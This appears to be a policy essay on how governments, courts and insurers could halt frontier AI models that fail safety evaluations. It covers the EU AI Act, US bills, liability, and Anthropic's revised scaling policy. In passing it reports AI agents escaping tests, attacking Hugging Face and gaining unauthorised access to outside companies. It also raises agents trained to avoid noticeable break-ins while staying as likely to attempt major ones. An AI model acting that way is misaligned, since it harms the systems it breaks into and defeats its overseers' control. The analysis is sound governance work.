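Several developers had by then disclosed that models had escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies. Soares recounts that OpenAI had also failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers.

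OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as the source for this. One topic of the requests was whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not escape.

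On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company, let alone a withdrawal order.

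Four months is a short time, and the Commission lacked the relevant powers when the Hugging Face attack happened in July. But the attack was public and had a victim who wanted answers. A failed evaluation may be private and have no victim, so it would probably attract attention more slowly.

### Does the Act cover models that are still in testing?

The success of the investigations may depend on an exemption for research. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Both summer incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

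The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties on the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55 supports this view, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development. It would be strange to require a company to reduce those risks but give the regulator no say until development is over. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

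Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not intend them to, so a court might decide that an accidental escape does not count as real-world testing.

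In a legal memorandum, Apollo Research argued that the exemption for testing ends when a company starts using a system internally, because that amounts to putting it into service. On this view, a model that hundreds of engineers use to write code is no longer in testing, even if no customer has ever seen it. The Act's introductory notes give this argument mixed support. They say the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely internally, but only if this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A frontier developer that relies on an unreleased model to build its next product would have trouble meeting the first condition.

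The broader reading seems better where a company later releases the model, because the Commission can then treat earlier testing as part of the company's assessment of that model. It is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. This is a serious gap, since a company may still be tempted to use a model in research when it is too dangerous to sell. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should amend the Act to cover testing. A short amendment bringing internal use and dangerous tests of models with systemic risk under Article 55 would be safer than waiting several years for a court to decide.

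Even then, Article 93 would need attention, because the Act does not plainly authorise the Commission to halt a training run. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are things a company does to a product. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, which might include a pause in internal use.

### Amodei's proposal for the United States

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, the one that announced Anthropic's six-week delay, goes further than the EU on this point. Amodei outlined federal legislation based on five principles:

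1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with hardly any human involvement.
5. The government would help pace development at the frontier, and could block risky training.

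The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Most of the rules examined so far focus on release, but this one would delay an internal use even if no test had failed. That would give evaluators time to find problems before the model influenced its successor. The government also wouldn't have to argue about whether a threshold had been crossed, although someone would still have to decide which models count as much stronger.

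Anthropic is trying out such a wait on its own models, but for only 14 days, less than a quarter of even the shorter period. The difference fits the argument for a common rule, because two weeks may be as long as a company thinks it can wait while its rivals carry on. OpenAI paused part of its training for about that long in August. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic wants the law to require more than it is willing to do. Anthropic can also shorten or drop its trial whenever it likes, which a developer could not do with a statutory wait.

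Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough. For years he has relied on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He still believes in this approach but now wants legislation as well, which is significant because he heads a company founded partly to show that voluntary action works.

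The outline leaves important questions open, including whether an official could block a training run immediately or would first have to persuade a judge. If Congress required the official to persuade a judge first, as Anthropic's leaked October draft did for dangerous models, the power to block training would be much weaker than it sounds.

### A bill in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these obligations, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

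The penalty is a minimum, unlike the caps in California and New York, so a court could set it high enough to deter developers. The ban applies to a developer that refuses testing, but the bill does not clearly forbid the release of a model that fails the tests. The programme would give Congress evidence for a later, permanent system, which might include licensing.

| | What the government could stop | When |
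|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale of a model in the EU | When necessary and appropriate, or as an emergency measure |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Deployment | When the developer does not take part in testing |
| Anthropic's October draft | A dangerous model | When a federal court agrees |
| Amodei's November outline | Risky training, and early use of a new model to build the next | Left for legislation to settle |

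A small change to the bill would give the department something close to a stop power. Congress could allow the department to extend the ban on deployment for a fixed period when a model fails, and to renew the extension if it gives new reasons. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, the bill will lapse and a new one would have to start from the beginning anyway.

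### Would the largest companies capture the authority?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that only the biggest companies can afford.

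Sacks has a reasonable case. Risk reports, audits and resident evaluators cost almost nothing relative to the size of a $1.5 trillion company, but they could ruin a start-up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had already backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. When competitors agree that everyone should slow down, a regulator has good reason to ask who benefits. A power to block risky training could also keep the current leaders ahead if officials trusted familiar companies more than newcomers.

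Yet some parts of the plan would hurt the leading developers most. A waiting period that applies only to much stronger models delays whoever has just built one and gives competitors two or three months to catch up. Lawmakers can limit the other burdens by exempting smaller models, as the EU does with its computing threshold. Exemptions based on revenue, like California's, are riskier because they can cover a well-funded start-up that has little revenue.

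The movement of staff between regulators and companies is harder to deal with. Officials who hope for a job at a developer may hesitate to halt its best product, and nearly everyone with the right knowledge has worked for a developer or might like to. Banning officials from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave the agency would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

### Do officials know enough?

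The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR has six people inside Anthropic alone, and at that rate the unit could watch six companies closely if it did nothing else. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough resources, expertise or political backing.

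The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but the organisations that know frontier models best learned about them by working with the companies, so the Commission might have to choose between an evaluator with recent experience and one with no ties to developers.

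As with certificates, how much expertise an authority needs depends on the failure. It could start by halting models with clear faults, such as a filter that users can bypass by rewording a request, and could order longer waits or more testing where specialists disagree. It would still make mistakes, some of which would keep useful models from people who need them. Short-term orders that lapse unless the authority renews them would limit the damage.

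### When the government wants fewer limits

The case for a public authority depends on the government wanting more caution than the developer does, but in 2026 the Pentagon wanted less than Anthropic did. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

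Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

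The Pentagon was acting as a customer, not overruling a failed evaluation. But the case points to a risk in designing a public authority, because a government that can halt a product can also threaten to halt it unless the developer drops its limits on military use. The government may also be reluctant to stop some models, since an intelligence agency could want a model that fails an evaluation because it is so good at hacking. The EU could face the same problem, because its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

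One protection is to give the power to an agency with no role in buying AI, and to let it consider only the danger a model poses. Officials would have to publish their reasons, with secrets removed, so that it would be easier to tell if they were using the power as a threat in some other dispute. Court review is another protection, but its timing matters. If officials must win a case before they can act, as in Anthropic's October draft, the model may be on sale for months. If they can act first, a vindictive order may do a lot of harm before a judge cancels it. A law could let an order take effect at once and expire after, say, 30 days unless a court had confirmed it. That would limit how long an official could misuse the power and still stop the model when that does the most good.

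## The case for liability and insurance

An official who can stop a model can misuse that power, and may understand the model less well than its developer. Liability law gives no official that power. The developer decides whether to go ahead, but must pay anyone its model injures.

Liability makes a developer count other people's losses among its own costs. Suppose the developer in the biology example would gain $1 billion by releasing its model with the faulty filters, but its own staff think this creates a 1% chance of an attack that does $200 billion of damage. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the release would cost it $2 billion on average, so it would repair the filters. Nobody outside the company would have to set a threshold or judge a test. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability therefore directly addresses the main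 policy problem, which is that frontier developers put other people at risk.

An insurer that takes on part of the developer's risk will want to see the test results and will charge higher premiums if they are bad. The developer then pays for the danger even if the attack never happens.

### What a failed evaluation adds to a lawsuit

Tort law decides when someone who injures another person must pay compensation. In most American cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If repairing the filters would cost $300 million in lost sales and remove a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage, the repair would prevent $500 million in expected damage, so skipping it would be negligent by this test.

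A failed evaluation shows that the developer knew of the danger, and may suggest how large it was. It also helps in the biology example, where a criminal carried out the attack. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's crime unless the company could have foreseen it. A developer would find it hard to argue that the crime was unforeseeable if its own testers had described it in a report.

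Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain risky even when people are careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite as an example and thinks frontier AI belongs in the same category. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, agrees, arguing that developers cannot remove all the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

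A failed evaluation could help either side in an argument over strict liability. The plaintiff can use it to show that the model was dangerous. But if three weeks of work would have fixed the model's filters, the developer can argue that the danger came from carelessness, so the ordinary negligence rule should apply. If a court imposes strict liability, the developer must pay for harm its model causes even if the model passed every test, so it has a reason to look for dangers the tests might miss.

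Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter. In California the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. A company usually has to pay punitive damages only if someone senior was responsible. A risk report that described the broken filters and carried the chief executive's approval would be close to ideal evidence for the victim.

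The Ford Pinto case is a well-known example of a jury considering a failed safety test. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and Ford sold the car without fixing the problem. After a crash badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, a California jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981. A company deciding whether to fix a problem found in testing might give more weight to the reduced award than to the original one.

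These claims normally require an injury. If a developer releases a model that has failed an evaluation and nothing happens, usually nobody can sue for damages, however reckless the decision was. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, tort law penalises a company for a chemical spill but not for having a substandard tank. An attorney general can sometimes seek a court order against a continuing danger, as California's has in the OpenAI case, but this relies on a public official, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

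Lawsuits are better at bringing out the truth after a disaster. Victims can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so a developer should expect a bad test result to come out. That may persuade some developers not to run the test. Victims may also struggle to show which model the attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. In the $200 billion example, if victims had only a 40% chance of winning, the release would cost the developer $800 million on average, less than its $1 billion gain.

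### When the developer cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so it expects to pay at most $1 billion. If it would gain $3 billion from the release, it makes at least $2 billion on average while imposing $10 billion of expected harm on everyone.

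Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it could not pay the damages a court would award. Liability therefore does not fully deter it. The firm also has little financial reason to make a disaster smaller, because once the damages pass $100 billion, an extra $900 billion costs it nothing.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay a $20 billion judgment, since their net assets run to hundreds of billions. Trout was less sure about the start-ups, which then included Anthropic, but by October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. So the large developers could pay for a serious accident, but none could pay for a trillion-dollar one. Anthropic's stock market value of about $1.5 trillion would not help much, because it depends on future profits that investors would no longer expect after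 a catastrophe.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's best-known proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil starts from the fact that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer had taken.

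In the example above, the firm expects to pay $1 billion of a $10 billion expected harm, which leaves $9 billion unpaid. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. For the firm to face the missing $9 billion, the punitive damages after that accident would have to be:

$9 billion ÷ 0.2 = $45 billion

The firm could just about pay this award, and the prospect of paying it would make the release unprofitable. But the award would be 450 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil acknowledges that this is far from current law. His summary for non-lawyers, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the law's two main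 failings.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that such a use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might be unconstitutional, and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Trout also argues that small accidents that reliably point to larger ones may be hard to find, and that developers may learn little from an occasional enormous award, since it would depend on a jury's guess about a catastrophe that did not happen.

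Another problem is that a developer could prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. For example, it might train its agents to avoid minor break-ins that people would notice, without making them any less likely to attempt a major one. Weil concedes this, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. The limit is sensible, but a jury would have to decide a question on which AI researchers often disagree.

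Some scholars who favour liability want it to play a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Dean Ball is more sceptical and points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. Few therefore produce findings of fact or precedents from which the next developer could learn what it must do.

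Even under Weil's proposal, a failed evaluation with no accident would lead to no damages.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to hold enough insurance to pay for a disaster. The insurer would charge for the risk in advance, and victims could claim from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt. Weil now combines this idea with strict liability and punitive damages. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a version in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous abilities. If an evaluation showed that a model had crossed a threshold, the developer would need a larger policy, so the result could cost it money straight away.

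The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear plants while they faced unlimited liability for an accident. The operator of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

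Two features of nuclear insurance would be useful for AI. A nuclear plant can't keep its licence without insurance, so an insurer that refused cover could in effect shut it down. The shared layer of insurance, in which all operators contribute to the cost of one operator's accident, also gives each a reason to worry about the others' safety. If six AI developers each had to pay up to $10 billion towards a rival's disaster, they would take much more interest in whether the rival had ignored a failed evaluation.

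But $16 billion is small compared with the cost of a major nuclear disaster. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then roughly $70 billion. The cap also protects operators from the largest losses, which leaves much of the judgment-proof problem in place. American nuclear plants also have a regulator that inspects them and can shut them down, so Price-Anderson is not evidence that insurance can replace a regulator.

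Trout also examined the nuclear precedent in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) and concluded that AI developers' liability for a narrow set of catastrophes should be strict, limited in amount and exclusive, so that victims would sue the developer and not its customers. For disasters too large for private insurers, he proposed that the government sell the insurance and charge according to the risk. With a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, the fair premium would be $10 billion, which would stop nearly any release. This solves the judgment-proof problem in principle, but a government agency would have to estimate the 1%, so public officials would still be judging the evaluation.

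### What European law covers

From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). EU countries have to put the directive into national law, and Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

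The directive makes a failed evaluation very useful to a victim who sues the developer. Once the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer that had discovered the defect in its own tests could not use that defence. The developer also remains liable if a criminal contributed to the harm.

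The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. If an AI agent lost a customer's money, for example, the company selling it would not be liable under these rules, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Only individuals can claim, and only over products on the market. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI, both because it is a company and because OpenAI's agents were still in testing. The market requirement also means that the directive puts no direct pressure on a developer to stop training a model or using it internally.

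The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for individuals and companies to prove that someone's fault in developing or using AI had harmed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support the Commission's president disagreed in the European Parliament in October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. The centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough.

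### American cases and bills

American courts have begun to treat AI services as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The case might have set an important precedent, but the companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, as one would expect from Ball's argument. In a separate case that began in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of the model he used. If courts accept such arguments, how a developer tested its model could matter to a negligence claim even if no test produced a bad result.

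The attack on Hugging Face raised a newer problem because no human had told the agents to carry it out. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning investors that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Since January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to argue as a defense that the AI acted autonomously, though victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

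The harm also has to be worth suing over. Porcaro describes the data the agents reportedly took as fairly benign, since it consisted of answers to a hacking test. Ordinary damages for an incident like that might be far less than a developer gains by carrying on, and Weil's punitive damages are meant to fill that gap.

Politicians have become more interested in liability since the attack. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties later pushed to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

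In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work and could have side effects. It could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download, since they would have to pay for harm from uses they could not control. It might also push AI companies to compete with their own customers, because a developer that must pay for harm a customer causes with its model may prefer to run the service itself.

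### Insurers are pulling back

Compulsory insurance requires insurers that are willing to sell it, and in 2026 many were becoming less willing to cover AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional mistakes. Many other policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

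Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI. Trout thinks the developers' own insurance probably covers small accidents but almost certainly excludes war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. It also limits the payout on each claim, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout estimates that any company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, or 2% of the damage in the trillion-dollar example.

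Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurers had also not paid all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), even though copyright claims are a much more familiar risk than AI-assisted attacks.

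Insurance exclusions put some pressure on developers, because a company without insurance pays for its own accidents. But they also leave no insurer examining the evaluations. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to rebuild the market, with the aim that insurance should speed up AI rather than slow it down. A market designed for that purpose might do little to make developers halt.

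### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. The case for insurance as a form of regulation therefore depends on insurers doing enough to offset it.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often make their customers more careful. An insurer, like a regulator, has to work out how likely harm is and which precautions are worthwhile. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, insist on safety rules or refuse to cover them. Trout adds that insurers have sometimes paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws.

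Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this happens less often than its supporters think. Trout summarises the sceptics' examples, which include insurers that charged too little to win business and others that encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information. An insurer can also protect itself without making anyone safer, by raising the price, capping the payout or excluding the risk, as with the exclusions of 2026.

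Frontier AI looks like a hard case. Insurers have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a price, and their experience with hacking may not transfer. Standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, according to a figure in Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*. (Hinton's article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers better evidence about AI.)

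Trout thinks insurers could still reduce catastrophic risk, but only if the government intervenes. He suggests requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and banning them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but it did not fund the research.

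An advantage of joint ownership is that developers would be much more willing than an ordinary insurer to refuse to cover a rival. An ordinary insurer with six customers would lose about a sixth of its income by refusing one, so it might hesitate. The developers would have to pay for a rival's disaster and would also gain if the rival's model stayed off the market. They might even be too willing to refuse, so the rival would need a right of appeal.

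### An insurance policy that could halt a model

A higher premium is unlikely to stop a developer from releasing a model that has failed a safety evaluation. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of cover, and a failed evaluation raises the chance of a full payout from 0.1% to 1% a year. The fair premium rises from $20 million to $200 million a year. A developer that expects to gain $1 billion from the release will pay the extra $180 million and go ahead. The policy would have to end the cover to stop the release.

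| What the policy would need | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| A test and a pass mark that the developer cannot change during the policy | The developer weakens the test after a bad result |
| An outside tester who sends the result directly to the insurer | The insurer learns of the failure after the release, or never |
| Suspension of cover if the developer goes ahead before passing a new test | The developer pays a higher premium and proceeds |
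| The same condition for training and internal use | The developer keeps using a model that it may not sell |
| A duty on the insurer to pay victims anyway and recover the money from the developer | Innocent people lose their compensation because the developer broke the rules |

Even a policy with all of these terms would not stop a developer that could operate without insurance. A law would have to make insurance a condition of developing or selling frontier models, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear plants. An authority would have to enforce that law, but it would only need to check whether the developer had valid insurance.

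Some insurers already use test results. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered insurance since 2018 that pays if an AI system performs worse than promised, and it examines the system before agreeing to terms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents alongside a standard that requires regular testing. Insurers can therefore base a policy on a test, but these products mainly cover ordinary business failures, and a company that fails the test can still sell its product uninsured.

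No publicly known insurance policy requires a frontier developer to halt after a failed evaluation. A private one could exist, since developers do not usually publish their policies, but an insurer with that power would have good reason to advertise it. Creating such a policy might not require a new law. Lenders often require borrowers to keep certain insurance, and Anthropic depends on outside companies for tens of billions of dollars in financing. If those companies made such a policy a condition of financing, losing cover could threaten Anthropic's funding as well as its protection from lawsuits.

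## The case against binding one developer to stop

Lenders who insisted on such a policy would bind one developer and leave its rivals free to carry on. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think this would do more harm than good, and Anthropic has come to agree. In 2023 it promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026.

### If one developer stops and the others don't

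Suppose the developer in the biology example halts for nine months to repair its filters, while two rivals keep selling models with equally weak filters. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can get it from either rival. The developer loses customers, so it has less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its RSP that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

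Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), which also quotes the remark, reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

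Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, doubts that a halt would set an example. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. If Anthropic stopped before it could prove the danger to others, it might look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He accepts that stopping alone could be right in some future situation, but he doesn't think anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to promise to stop.

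### How Anthropic's commitment changed

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models required stronger safeguards than it had in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

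Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the RSP and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

By May 2025, the exception had grown to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

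Version 3.0 went further by changing the starting point, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic might relax if rivals did not match them, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

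| Version of the RSP | If the safeguards are not ready | If rivals go ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use stopgaps, or else withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models if security is inadequate | Anthropic might lower its own requirements |
| February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | No general promise to delay |
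| July 2026 | As in February, but "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in February |

When it announced the change, Anthropic gave reasons besides competition. It said that its tests had been less conclusive than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a security standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers. RAND calls meeting this standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

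In Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both involve only "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automating AI research. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

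Neither promise covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a rival with poor safeguards is close behind. They might not cover the model in the biology example either, since a model can be dangerous in biology without being able to replace researchers. Anthropic does promise to keep its existing protections against biological misuse at least as strong, whatever rivals do. But Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep that promise. The sentence about other cases, which Anthropic added in April 2026 and called mostly a clarification, does not settle the matter, because a company can strongly consider a pause and then decide against it.

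### How much one halt achieves

The collective action argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one model with weak filters. It is weaker for accidents inside a company, because a rival's carelessness does not make a developer's own agents any less likely to escape. Suppose six developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9%. If one developer halts, it falls to about 4.9%, a reduction of about a sixth, even if no other developer halts. The halt could still backfire if customers and researchers moved to a company with looser controls, but nobody has good evidence of how many would move, because no leading developer has halted for long.

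Every developer can also cite its competitors' conduct to justify its own. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and makes the company's own adoption of them depend partly on what other developers do.

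OpenAI's conditions are the best of these, because they can be met only after a rival has acted, and they keep OpenAI's standards above the rival's. But OpenAI decides whether they are met. If three developers each think the other two are careless, all three can go ahead even if they sincerely want everyone to stop.

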